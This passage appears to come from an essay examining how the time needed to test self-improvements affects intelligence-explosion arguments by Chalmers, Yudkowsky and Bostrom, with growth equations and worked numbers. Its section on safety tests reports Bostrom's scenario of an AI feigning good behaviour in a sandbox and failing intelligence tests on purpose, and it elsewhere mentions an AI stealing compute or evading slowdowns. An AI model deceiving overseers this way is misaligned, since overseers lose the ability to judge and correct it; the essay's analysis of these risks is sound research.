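The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper. In his reply, Chalmers calls it "a mild disappointment" that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might largely determine whether his arguments succeeded. The complaint is slightly unfair to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who, according to Awret, argued that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability.

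Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already require every step to be at least $\delta$. That is correct, but claim (c) therefore has to guarantee steps of that size. McDermott also doubted that any method of improvement could be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he needed only a small extension to get from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would then invent new methods. He does not mention that these systems would also have to find out which of their new methods worked.

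Chalmers comments most directly on experiments in his reply to Aleksander, who held that designing a mind better than ours would require complete knowledge of our own. Chalmers answered that people could first copy a brain in software without understanding it, and could come to understand it later, "once one can experiment easily with the emulation".

Experiments on an emulation would be easier than experiments on a person because researchers can copy software. If the copies ran a thousand times faster than a brain, and their surroundings sped up to match, a year of learning would take less than nine hours. This is a good argument that some checking delays would shrink as computers improved. It applies best to changes whose effects appear inside the simulation.

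A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. It defines a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suspected that the limited capacity of the human brain would bring diminishing returns, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching.

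Checking is also a problem in the parody, because nobody can tell whether a superteacher's pupils are better teachers until those pupils have taught pupils of their own. Even if each generation of teachers were 10% better than the last, confirming each improvement would take years.

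## Yudkowsky's 2013 economics of reinvestment

Chalmers was disappointed that his commentators had neglected the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated nearly the same question as an investment problem. An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These improve its thinking, which it can then invest again. Yudkowsky called the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and thought the case for an intelligence explosion depended mainly on their size.

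Yudkowsky presented this as an open problem. He wanted researchers to restate each position in the debate as a set of growth curves and see which ones the historical evidence rules out. A return on investment is always measured over a period, such as 5% a year, so it is easier to see where testing time belongs in this approach than in Good's argument or Chalmers's.

### The pile in Chicago

Yudkowsky began with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1.

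Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, raised $k$ to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, coming from fragments that broke down some time after the original atom had split. Without them, $k$ would have been only 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons, which appear at once, had been enough to bring $k$ to 1.0006 by themselves, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same growth would have taken 1.4 seconds instead of 28 minutes.

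For an AI, $k$ is the reinvestment factor, which Yudkowsky did not estimate. He also said that he was not arguing by analogy, and he pointed out that an AI would look for ways around anything that slowed it down, whereas uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

In one of Yudkowsky's three cases, $k$ is below 1 and the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Most search problems become exponentially harder, so $w$ units of work might improve the AI only by $\log w$. A million units of work would then improve it by 13.8, and adding that gain to the original million would raise the next improvement by only about 0.00001. People might build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it was not worth the price.

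If $k$ is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has long reinvested its discoveries and grown roughly exponentially. AI would gradually speed up this growth, and people would have some chance to react.

The "intelligence explosion" needs a $k$ far above 1 and a short time between improvements. The AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals computing power, instead of waiting for someone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky thought this case was the most likely.

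Most of his evidence was about how hard it is to find better minds. He used the fossil record, as he had in the 2008 debate, and added an argument from brain size. Brains use a lot of energy, so if our ancestors had gained little from extra thinking, evolution would have responded to more efficient brain algorithms by shrinking the brain. Instead, human brains became about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so better algorithms must have made a larger brain more worthwhile. Like the fossil record, brain size gives little evidence of how long an AI would need to test a new version of itself.

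### Oversight set aside

Yudkowsky proposed first studying how fast an AI could improve if it were trying to improve as fast as possible. He therefore set aside the case of an AI designed not to improve "faster than its programmers can verify". He argued that there is little point in designing an AI to hold back if its maximum rate of improvement is already slow.

This is reasonable for human oversight, because programmers can decide whether to inspect each new version, and they need to know how fast the AI would improve without inspections to judge whether to require them. The AI's own checking is different, because even an AI that cares only about improving quickly has to tell good changes from bad ones, or it will install the bad ones too.

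Yudkowsky's rule for the unhindered case was to leave out obstacles "not already present in today's world". A worldwide agency that stamps out self-improving AI would be such an obstacle. Slow and noisy tests are already present, so by this rule they belong in the unhindered rate.

Yudkowsky did count one kind of checking as a delay. He wrote in a footnote that a "nice" project might require its AI to prove each change to itself correct by a fixed standard, so that the AI would keep the qualities its makers wanted. He expected this to cause "a large added delay" and to handicap the project against less restrained competitors. This check mainly protects the AI's goals, and a careless competitor can skip it without slowing itself down.

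### "Immediately reinvested"

Yudkowsky contrasted AI with natural selection and human engineers, saying that "each improvement that the AI found could be immediately reinvested". Natural selection produced *Homo erectus* but did not use that species' intelligence to choose the next mutations. An AI that improves its own design ability uses the result in its next search, which is a real advantage.

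Natural selection was slow partly because of how it tests new designs. By the formulas Yudkowsky gives, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or some 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. It also has only a 6% chance of spreading at all, so natural selection loses 94% of such mutations. An AI could do much better, though how much better depends on its tests.

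In Yudkowsky's sentence, "found" includes the checking, because an AI that has only thought of a promising change has not yet found an improvement. Once it knows that the change works, it can reinvest the gain immediately, but the time it spent finding out is part of the time between improvements.

This matters most for the kind of AI Yudkowsky thought might start the process. He guessed that it could be less clever than human computer scientists and make up for this by trying many more changes. Like EURISKO when it worked on microchips, it would need many tests for each improvement. He imagined, as one starting point, "a soup of self-modifying systems governed by a fitness evaluator", whose evaluator would test constantly.

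In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of such a loop. Over eight days, one AI agent proposed 99 rewrites of another agent's code. Each rewritten agent worked through a set of AI research tasks on a fixed budget, and the system kept it only if it beat the best version so far on hidden data. Seven rewrites passed, or about one every 27 hours. Evaluating a rewrite took far more resources than proposing it. Srikanth and colleagues also warn that one wrongly accepted rewrite can misdirect the later search, because every later version builds on it.

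The gains in that run were not reinvested in Yudkowsky's sense, since the same agent wrote all the changes. In a separate test, Srikanth and colleagues let one of the improved agents take over the rewriting. Its three runs ended with an average score of 0.780, against 0.782 for the original rewriter. The scores varied too much between runs to show which rewriter was better, and more runs would have been too expensive. Showing that an agent had become better at research tasks was therefore much easier than showing that it had become better at improving agents, which is what $k$ depends on. Lenat had likewise found that EURISKO's heuristics took more effort to test than its ordinary concepts.

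### Slow tests as delayed neutrons

Yudkowsky came closest to describing a checking delay when he discussed whether fast thinking is useful without fast senses and hands. He granted that researchers running on computers might soon be waiting for clumsy robots to do their experiments. An AI could invest in better equipment, but building it would take longer than rewriting an algorithm. The wait might act like "metaphorical delayed neutrons" and prevent the fastest kind of growth.

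The same reasoning applies to slow tests that involve no robot, such as training a new model for a month to learn whether a change works.

How much this slows growth depends on which improvements need the slow tests. Suppose that each improvement leads to 1.2 further improvements of the same size, so that $k$ is 1.2. Of these, 0.9 come from changes that the AI can design and check within an hour, and 0.3 from changes that need a month of testing. The quick changes alone would die out after turning each improvement into about ten. Those ten lead to three more after a month, so the pace of improvement roughly triples every month. Now suppose that $k$ is still 1.2, but quick changes supply 1.1 and slow ones 0.1. The quick changes then sustain themselves, and the pace rises by 10% an hour, or about tenfold a day.

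Slow tests therefore prevent the fastest growth only if the changes an AI can check quickly are not enough to keep $k$ above 1. Yudkowsky could reply that an AI would choose changes it can check quickly for this reason. But he also expected changes to the AI's own code to "hit a ceiling" at some point, and the ones that are quick to check may run out first.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into a formal model. An improvement speeds up research only after a time $\tau$, when it returns as part of a validated successor. Whether gains grow from one development cycle to the next depends on

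$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that survives the development process, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow if $R$ is above 1, whatever the delay. But the rate at which they grow can never exceed

$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}$$

With $R = 2$ and a six-month delay, which Burtsev considers plausible but did not measure, a small gain can at most double every six months. More researchers or computing power cannot raise that limit unless they shorten the delay.

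Checking affects two parameters in this model. A slow test lengthens $\tau$, which slows the process but cannot stop it. A test that rejects good upgrades lowers $\chi$, which can push $R$ below 1. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a related danger, the "Evaluation Problem", in which self-improvement might stall, or even make the system worse, if good feedback does not become available as fast as the system improves.

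Yudkowsky doubted that the wait for experiments would look long from outside. He pictured a fast AI as a whole civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, drawing every possible conclusion from existing data and planning the quickest route to better tools. In a footnote, he imagined it complaining that it had waited twenty thousand subjective years for its custom-made proteins, while only four days had passed for everyone else. Four days is a short delay if the AI needs to wait only once, but if every round of self-improvement includes such a wait, at most 91 rounds can fit in a year.

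### A hundredfold in a year, or a thousandth in an hour

To explain why an AI would rather rewrite its code than build chip factories, Yudkowsky compared two investments. One returns 100-fold in a year. The other returns only 1.001-fold, a gain of a tenth of a percent, but it does so in an hour. He called the first "vastly inferior" if the AI can keep reinvesting its gains. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and

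$$1.001^{8760} \approx 6{,}300$$

so the hourly investment does win by a wide margin, provided that the hour includes everything the AI has to do before it can reinvest. If each step takes a day with its checks, the AI completes 365 steps in a year and improves only 1.44-fold. The ranking flips once a step takes longer than about 1.9 hours. If designing the change takes the full hour, 54 minutes of testing is enough to make the yearly investment better.

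Small gains are also hard to detect. Suppose the old version answers 50% of questions correctly and the new one 50.05%, which is a tenth of a percent better. If the two versions answer separate random sets of questions, each has to answer about eight million before the difference is twice its standard error. Chess programs, which Yudkowsky used as an example of fast progress in algorithms, have the same problem. After 1,251 games, the rating of one leading program was still uncertain by about 23 points. Narrowing this to one point would have taken around 660,000 games.

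Some small gains are much easier to confirm than others. If a change makes a program a tenth of a percent faster, a computer can confirm it by counting operations. Testing both versions on the same questions also removes much of the noise. But a 100-fold improvement would be obvious from a handful of trials, so a comparison that counts only the returns, and not the work of checking them, favours small steps.

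### Testing many changes together

An AI could collect 24 hourly changes, test them together in a single day-long trial, and write the next 24 while the trial runs. Apart from the first day's wait, this restores the full 6,300-fold growth. The combined gain is also easier to detect. A hundred changes of 0.1% compound to about 10.5%, which takes roughly 700 questions per version to detect, compared with eight million for a single change.

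Real experiments show that this can work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent spend two days trying to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Fortune (2026), it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Each experiment typically took five minutes. VentureBeat reports that the 20 changes together cut the training time of a larger model from 2.02 hours to 1.80. On average, the agent found a helpful change every 2.4 hours, and each one cut training time by about 0.6%. But the agent was improving a different model, so these gains did not make the agent itself better at research.

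The reply works less well when changes interact. A batch of 24 changes contains 276 pairs. Suppose that one pair in 100 conflicts, and that the AI has to discard any batch with a conflict. Only about 6% of the batches will pass. Smaller batches pass more often but contain fewer gains, and with these figures the best size is about ten changes.

| How the AI tests its changes | Improvement in a year |
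|---|---|
| One change an hour, checks included | 6,300-fold |
| One change a day, checks included | 1.44-fold |
| 24 changes a day in one batch, no conflicts | 6,300-fold |
| 24 changes a day, one pair in 10,000 conflicts | 5,000-fold |
| 24 changes a day, one pair in 100 conflicts | 1.7-fold |
| 10 changes a day, one pair in 100 conflicts | 10-fold |

The conflict rates are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the design. Batching almost eliminates the delay from slow tests if conflicts are rare, but if they are common, even the best batch size leaves the AI worse off than it would be with the investment that returns 100-fold in a year.

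An AI could also try to repair a failed batch. Halving the batch repeatedly finds a single bad change quickly, as in the example of Hanson's city. Halving is less reliable when two good changes conflict, because the split may put them in different halves. Both halves then pass, and the fault returns when the AI recombines them.

Batches can also include useless parts alongside useful ones. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which parts of their final agent produced its gains. It included a rule meant to avoid choosing solutions with lucky scores, but when they replayed the rule on later runs, they found that it had never changed a choice. Such parts do no harm by themselves, but they make the next version harder to understand and can conflict with later changes.

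Yudkowsky stressed that many discoveries have to come one after another, and cited the software engineers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month. This sets another limit, because the AI can't run two tests in the same batch if the result of one determines which change is worth trying in the other.

### Laboratories that close at night

Yudkowsky also argued that most research fields are limited by how fast people think rather than by instruments. Most laboratories close overnight so that the researchers can sleep. If instruments were the main limit, someone would keep them running, as happens in astronomy and high-energy physics, where time on the equipment is scarce. He concluded that researchers who did not need sleep would speed up most fields.

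This is good evidence about researchers who think at human speed. But if a laboratory keeps its instruments fully busy for eight hours a day, running them around the clock can only triple the number of experiments. Researchers who thought three times as fast would use up that spare capacity. If they thought a thousand times as fast, they would spend nearly all their time waiting, unless they could learn far more from each experiment or obtain many more instruments. A closed laboratory may also still be running experiments, as when biologists go home while their cultures grow.

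AI laboratories don't fit the pattern, because their computers run day and night. Karpathy's agent completed 126 experiments in one night, according to VentureBeat. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, AI research is limited by its instruments, as astronomy is. An AI would use the same computers to test its successor.

But constant use of chips doesn't prove that one more experiment would be worth much, for two reasons. An AI researcher thinks on the same kind of chips that run its experiments, so busy chips may mean that thinking is scarce rather than experiments. Chips are also expensive, and their owners would rather run a mediocre experiment than leave them idle. Yudkowsky thought that astronomers who merely worked twice as fast would be "twice as frustrated about telescope time", but he allowed that smarter scientists might ask better questions and learn more from the data they already had.

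For AI research, the issue is whether greater intelligence can make up for a shortage of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that compute for experiments could become a bottleneck if compute and model capability are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The fact that computers can run nonstop doesn't settle the issue. Researchers have since used growth models to try to estimate from data how well one can substitute for the other.

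## Bostrom's model of optimization power and recalcitrance, 2014

Yudkowsky had asked for growth curves that researchers could compare with history. A year later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described the speed of a takeoff with one equation in two quantities, optimization power and recalcitrance.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, defines the takeoff as beginning when a machine reaches the "human baseline", meaning the abilities of an ordinary adult in a developed country with the information and tools of 2014. It ends when the machine is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time to train experts and negotiate treaties. A moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, leaving people able to do little beyond what they have already prepared. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff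 was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one.

### Effort divided by difficulty

The equation is

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by its quality, so an hour of a good engineer's work counts for more than an hour of a poor one's. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, measured as the effort needed for each unit of added intelligence. If a team puts in 100 units of effort in a month and the system gains five units of intelligence, its recalcitrance is 20.

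Bostrom noted that anyone who knew the effort and the resulting improvement could calculate recalcitrance from them. The figure would include everything that made the effort less productive, whether the team was short of ideas or spent most of its time on tests.

Recalcitrance usually rises as the work goes on, because designers make the easiest improvements first, but it can also fall. Bostrom compared this to a jigsaw puzzle, which starts easily with the corners and edges, becomes harder in the middle, and gets easier again when few pieces are left.

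### Algorithms, content and hardware

There are three ways to improve a machine that has reached roughly human level: better algorithms, more content and more hardware. Bostrom found algorithms the hardest to judge. If a system lacks only one key insight, supplying it might take the system from below human level to far above it in a single step. He also imagined an AI with two subsystems, one full of specialised techniques and the other able to reason about anything. While the general reasoner is the weaker of the two, improving it does not raise the AI's overall performance, so the AI appears hard to improve. Once it overtakes the other subsystem, every further gain shows in overall performance. He also borrowed Yudkowsky's suggestion that people exaggerate the distance between a dull person and Einstein, which may be tiny on a scale that includes mice.

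A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, objected that two of these three arguments explain how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but give no reason to expect it to be low. The example of the two subsystems also shows how checking upgrades can fail. A developer who tested only the whole AI would see no benefit from real improvements to the general reasoner, and might discard them.

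By content, Bostrom meant what a system knows, including its stored facts and specialised skills. He imagined an AI that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at computer speed. It reads the whole Library of Congress within a few weeks and is then at least weakly superintelligent. Checking what it has learned would be quick for questions with known answers but slower for practical skills. Another commenter in the reading group argued that real learning comes from experience and setbacks.

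More hardware lets the same program run faster or in more copies. Bostrom estimated that a project with a million dollars could multiply the computing power of an AI that runs on one personal computer by thousands. Custom chips might multiply it by another ten or a hundred, while new factories would take years. Adding hardware needs very little checking, because a second copy of a working system also works. Bostrom was less sure that more hardware would improve the quality of an AI's thinking.

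Much of Bostrom's case depends on "overhangs", reserves of hardware or content that a machine could quickly use once it reached human level. Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* doubted that developers would leave such reserves untouched until then. They were largely right about content, since developers now train language models on a large part of the internet's text from the start. Further improvement therefore has to come more from better algorithms, which need the most checking.

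### The crossover

Optimization power has three sources:

$$O = O_{\text{system}} + O_{\text{project}} + O_{\text{world}}$$

In Bostrom's model, optimization power comes from three sources: the system's work on itself, the work of the team that runs it, and whatever the project can use from the rest of the world, such as faster chips. At first nearly all of it comes from people, and it grows as a promising project attracts money and staff. The crossover is the point at which the system contributes more than the other two sources combined. From then on, any gain in the system's capability also increases the effort that goes into improving it.

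*Superintelligence 6* makes a calculation for Google much like the one Yudkowsky made for Engelbart's laboratory. If Google made searching 10% faster, its employees would save only about 0.05% of their working time, so the company is far from the crossover. Hanson doubts that one small project could outpace the world, and his doubt also applies to whether such a project could reach the crossover.

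Bostrom required the system to be ahead "across all significant dimensions of improvement". If checking is one of those dimensions, an AI that does all the design work but relies on people to judge the results has not reached the crossover. Anthropic expects human review of Claude's code to be a bottleneck, which would be an example. Looking only at the AI's share of design work can therefore make the crossover seem closer than it is.

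### Two growth curves

Bostrom worked out two cases. In the first, the system supplies all the optimization power, which equals its intelligence $I$, and recalcitrance is a constant $k$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{k}, \qquad I = Ae^{t/k}$$

Here $A$ is the starting level. Growth is exponential because a system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. Intelligence doubles every $0.69k$. Bostrom thought the doubling time might be only seconds if the improvements came from algorithms or overhangs.

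In the second case, recalcitrance falls. Bostrom supposed that outside effort stays at a constant level $c$ before the crossover and that the system's capability nevertheless doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of better chips and software combined. For constant effort to produce growth proportional to $I$, recalcitrance must be $1/I$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c}{1/I} = cI$$

If the system then adds its own effort, the total is $c + I$, and

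$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c+I}{1/I} = (c+I)\,I$$

At the crossover, $I$ equals $c$. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain takes just under 18 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. Once $I$ is much larger than $c$, outside effort hardly matters and the equation is close to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I^2$$

Starting from $I = 1$, its solution is $I = 1/(1-t)$, which goes to infinity at $t = 1$.

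Bostrom offered both cases as illustrations and expected physical limits to end the second kind of growth. But long before the curve reaches infinity, it requires the tenth doubling after the crossover to take less than 19 hours, including checks.

### Checking as difficulty or as lost effort

Suppose that half of all effort goes into tests. One way to enter this in the equation is to say that each unit of added intelligence now takes twice as much work, which doubles recalcitrance. Another is to say that only half of the effort goes into design, which halves optimization power. The rate of improvement is the same either way. In general, if a share $s$ of effort goes into checking,

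$$\frac{(1-s)\,O}{R} = \frac{O}{R/(1-s)}$$

where $O$ is optimization power and $R$ is recalcitrance. The choice does no harm as long as whoever uses the equation makes it once. But anyone who estimates recalcitrance by asking how hard it is to think of improvements, and then counts all of the AI's intelligence as optimization power, has left checking out of both.

Bostrom's second case needs the whole of recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises, including whatever part of it consists of checking. To see how much depends on this, let one part of recalcitrance fall as before and another part, $v$, stay constant:

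$$R = \frac{1}{I} + v, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{1/I + v} = \frac{I^2}{1+vI}$$

This modification is only an illustration. It does not appear in Bostrom's book, and nobody has measured $v$. The time needed to get from 1 to any higher level $I$ is

$$T = 1 - \frac{1}{I} + v \ln I$$

The last row of the table covers a harsher case, in which the checking part rises in proportion to intelligence.

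| Recalcitrance | Time to $I = 10$ | Time to $I = 1{,}000$ | Time to $I = 1{,}000{,}000$ | Late growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/I$ | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Infinite at time 1 |
| $1/I + 0.1$ | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.38 | Exponential, doubling every 0.07 |
| $1/I + 1$ | 3.20 | 7.91 | 14.8 | Exponential, doubling every 0.69 |
| $1/I + 0.1I$ | 1.80 | 101 | About 100,000 | Linear |

With $v = 0.1$, checking takes 9% of the effort at the start, half once intelligence has grown tenfold, and 99% once it has grown a thousandfold. A developer who measured recalcitrance early would see it falling almost as fast as $1/I$ and could easily expect intelligence to become infinite in finite time.

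A constant $v$ turns Bostrom's second case into something like his first, because recalcitrance is effectively constant once the falling part is negligible. He thought constant recalcitrance could still produce an extremely fast takeoff, and he was right if the constant is small enough. With $v = 0.01$, the system no longer reaches infinity in finite time, but the thousandfold gain still takes only 1.07 units of time.

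### Why waiting fits neither quantity

In this example, $v$ is a cost in effort, so a more intelligent AI or a bigger team gets through the checks faster. Some checks mostly take time rather than effort. Suppose the AI must instead wait 0.069 units of time at each doubling for the results of a test. If the AI supplies all the effort itself, this adds as much time as $v = 0.1$, and the thousandfold gain again takes 1.69.

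If the project applies ten times as much effort throughout, the total time falls from 1.69 to 0.17 when checking is work. When checking is a wait, the total falls only to 0.79, because the extra effort shortens only the design time.

Counting the wait as recalcitrance would therefore make the system seem harder to improve whenever people worked harder on it. Counting it as lost optimization power is no better, because the deduction grows as design speeds up. The AI is idle for 41% of the time in the original case and 87% with ten times the effort. Bostrom's equation is useful because it separates the effort put into improving a system from the difficulty of improving it, and the wait doesn't belong in either term.

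Bostrom allowed for a wait in one case, that of making people more intelligent by selecting or editing embryos. He treated the "inevitable maturational lag" while the children grow up as a limit separate from recalcitrance, and thought it counted strongly against a fast or moderate takeoff. The lag is partly a checking delay, since nobody can be sure how well a genetic change has worked until the child has developed.

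Bostrom did not apply the same reasoning to machines. An AI can copy its memories and skills into another copy of itself, so the copy does not have to learn them again. But an AI with a new architecture may need a long period of training before anyone can tell how capable it is. Good had similarly expected the first ultraintelligent machine to need teaching.

A thousandfold gain in a week requires a doubling about every 17 hours. A day-long test for each doubling would make that pace impossible unless the AI made the gain in one or two large leaps, as it might after finding a missing insight. A moderate takeoff could still happen with tests that last weeks.

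### Trial and error in the rest of the book

Neither the chapter on takeoff speed nor its notes include a term for testing or debugging an upgrade, but Bostrom mentioned trials in several places. He expected a "seed AI", one able to improve its own architecture, to rely at first on trial and error, new information and help from programmers. Later it should understand its own workings well enough to engineer new algorithms. That understanding comes close to a reason for leaving testing out, because an AI that can predict the effect of a change has less need to try it. But he didn't say how complete the understanding would have to be, and an AI might know exactly how its learning algorithm works and still be unable to predict what a successor will learn with it.

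Like Chalmers, Bostrom thought that experiments on an emulated brain would be easy. Programmers could add neurons to one region, for example, and see how performance changed. But a change to the emulation's memory could take much longer to judge than a change to its eyesight.

The book's largest estimate of the computing power needed for testing comes in an earlier chapter, on whether programmers could create human-level AI by imitating evolution. Such a search has to evaluate its candidates, which plausibly means simulating how their brains develop, learn and think. Bostrom calculated that simulating the nervous systems of a billion years of evolution within one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second. The most powerful supercomputer of 2013 performed about $3 \times 10^{16}$. He thought a better-designed search could reduce the requirement, perhaps by a factor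 of $10^5$ or perhaps $10^{25}$.

Nearly all of this computation is checking, since generating a random mutation takes almost none. Bostrom used the estimate to discuss how hard it would be to reach human-level intelligence, and he did not ask how much testing would remain once an AI took over from blind search. His very wide range for the possible savings suggests he couldn't have given a precise answer.

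In a note to a later chapter, Bostrom made a similar allowance for other technologies. If clever design and modelling cannot replace physical experiments in fields such as biotechnology, a superintelligence's advantage there may depend on its access to laboratory equipment. He did not extend this point to experiments on the AI itself.

### Tests for safety

Bostrom wrote far more about testing whether an AI is safe. One proposal is to keep the AI in a "sandbox", a controlled environment, and release it only if it behaves well. He objected that an AI with harmful goals would also behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. It might even fail difficult intelligence tests on purpose to avoid alarming its programmers. That would make upgrade validation unreliable as well, because the programmers would no longer know how capable the AI was.

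Bostrom also discussed tripwires, which are tests that shut the system down if it does something dangerous. For instance, a developer might install a fake internet connection and see whether an AI that is not supposed to seek access tries to use it.

In Bostrom's most detailed scheme, which resembles a procedure for approving upgrades, developers try each enhancement on a few members of a group of emulated people, and a panel of members who have not received it studies the effects. The rest get the enhancement only if the panel is satisfied that it has not corrupted anyone's motives. Bostrom saw that the panel's tests would be hard to design, because the panel could validate them only on minds at the existing level of ability but would have to use them on more capable ones. Small steps and long tests would help, but he wrote that such caution would "raise the cost and slow progress".

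He even put a figure on supervision. Suppose that there is one supervisor for every two workers, one higher supervisor for every two supervisors, and so on. The supervisors at all levels then number at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \cdots = 1$$

for each worker. At equal cost per mind, supervision takes up to half of all the computing power. Bostrom thought that a project without close competitors could afford this but that one in a race might not.

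All of this concerns checking the AI's goals. Bostrom recognised that this check takes time and computing power, and that careful projects could fall behind because of it. But the problem he raises with the panel's tests applies equally to tests of ability. To confirm that an exam separates good researchers from bad ones, developers must give it to researchers whose quality they already know, and an upgraded AI may be better than any of them.

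### A quantity that absorbs everything

Bostrom said his equation would remain "merely qualitative" until someone specified how to measure its terms. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) complained that Bostrom had given no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the lack of a clear measure of intelligence among arguments against a technological singularity.

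A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* noted that a new computer might calculate twice as many square roots in the same time as the old one, but forecast the weather only a few days further ahead. It could count as twice as intelligent or only slightly more so, depending on the scale. If each doubling of speed adds one unit of intelligence, Bostrom's exponential case becomes steady growth. His second case still reaches infinity in finite time on that scale, so it is less sensitive to the choice of unit. A constant checking cost removes that infinity, and how explosive the growth looks then depends more on the unit.

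Benthall also showed that if optimization power and recalcitrance both rise in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, as in the last row of the table. He wrongly said that Bostrom never mentioned rising recalcitrance. Bostrom discussed diminishing returns and argued that a takeoff could be fast even with moderately rising recalcitrance, if optimization power rose quickly enough.

Benthall's own argument for high recalcitrance concerns prediction, which he considered part of any kind of intelligence. An AI can calculate more accurately or faster, but both have limits. It can't improve its initial assumptions by thought alone, because it needs data to tell which assumptions are better, and it has to interact with the outside world to collect that data. This is close to a point about checking self-improvements. Benthall concluded that the chance of an explosion could be negligible, but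 the existence of limits doesn't establish that, because they may lie far above human ability.

One reply to the charge that Bostrom left something out is that his equation is true by definition, as *Superintelligence 6* describes it. If recalcitrance is whatever effort it takes to gain a unit of intelligence, it already includes tests, failed experiments and every other difficulty. Bostrom seems to have used the word this broadly, since he said that laws against some experiments on digital minds could raise recalcitrance. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's criticisms, suggested another reply, which is to measure how much research AI systems do and how cheaply they do it, and leave intelligence undefined.

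Defining recalcitrance broadly enough to include the difficulty of checking improvements keeps Bostrom's equation valid but makes it harder to show that recalcitrance is low. Most of his evidence is that improvements are easy to find, which is not enough under this definition. A missing insight might be simple once someone has thought of it, but if it greatly changed an AI in one step, the AI would need a lot of testing before anyone could rely on it. His argument from hardware is stronger, because running more copies of a working program requires few new tests.

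The 18-month doubling time is Bostrom's best evidence because, like Solomonoff's four-year one, it already includes the cost of checking. Thorstad disputes that intelligence has grown nearly that fast. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that spending on chips had also risen, but thought that an 18-month doubling for a constant amount of effort was plausible once he included better software. If he was right, the trend is evidence against a large constant $v$. With constant outside effort, a large $v$ would have slowed the exponential growth until it was linear.

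However, the trend would look the same if one month of each 18-month doubling had been a wait that no amount of effort could shorten, as in the variation on Solomonoff's model. With such a wait, the thousandfold gain after the crossover would take about 27 months instead of 18, and the tenth doubling would take more than a month instead of less than a day.

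## Growth models that charge for experiments

Bostrom's measure of recalcitrance combines every difficulty of improving a system into one number. Later models treat one of those difficulties separately, the need for experiment compute, which is the computing power used to test research ideas rather than think them up. Much of the checking at an AI company uses this compute, so these models account for part of what the classic arguments left out.

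Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had already moved the debate away from a single machine redesigning itself. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year, because slightly weaker AI systems would be doing a lot of useful work before any system could take off suddenly. He gave no equation for experiments. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 covered hardware research, spending on compute and AI that can do only part of the work. Its central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to being able to do all of it.

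Since 2025, most of this work has been about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep improving their software on a fixed stock of chips. Checking is especially likely to matter here, because the amount of thinking multiplies without any more chips to run tests on.

### How well thinking can replace experiments

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

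$$Y = \left(aC^r + (1-a)L^r\right)^{1/r}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $C$ is experiment compute and $L$ is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts. The exponent $r$ sets how easily one input replaces the other, and is unrelated to the exponent in the growth law $dA/dt = kA^r$. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead,

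$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by $\sigma$%.

Suppose that $a = 0.5$ and $r = -1$, and that both inputs start at 1, so that output is also 1. With $C$ unchanged, the formula becomes

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/L}$$

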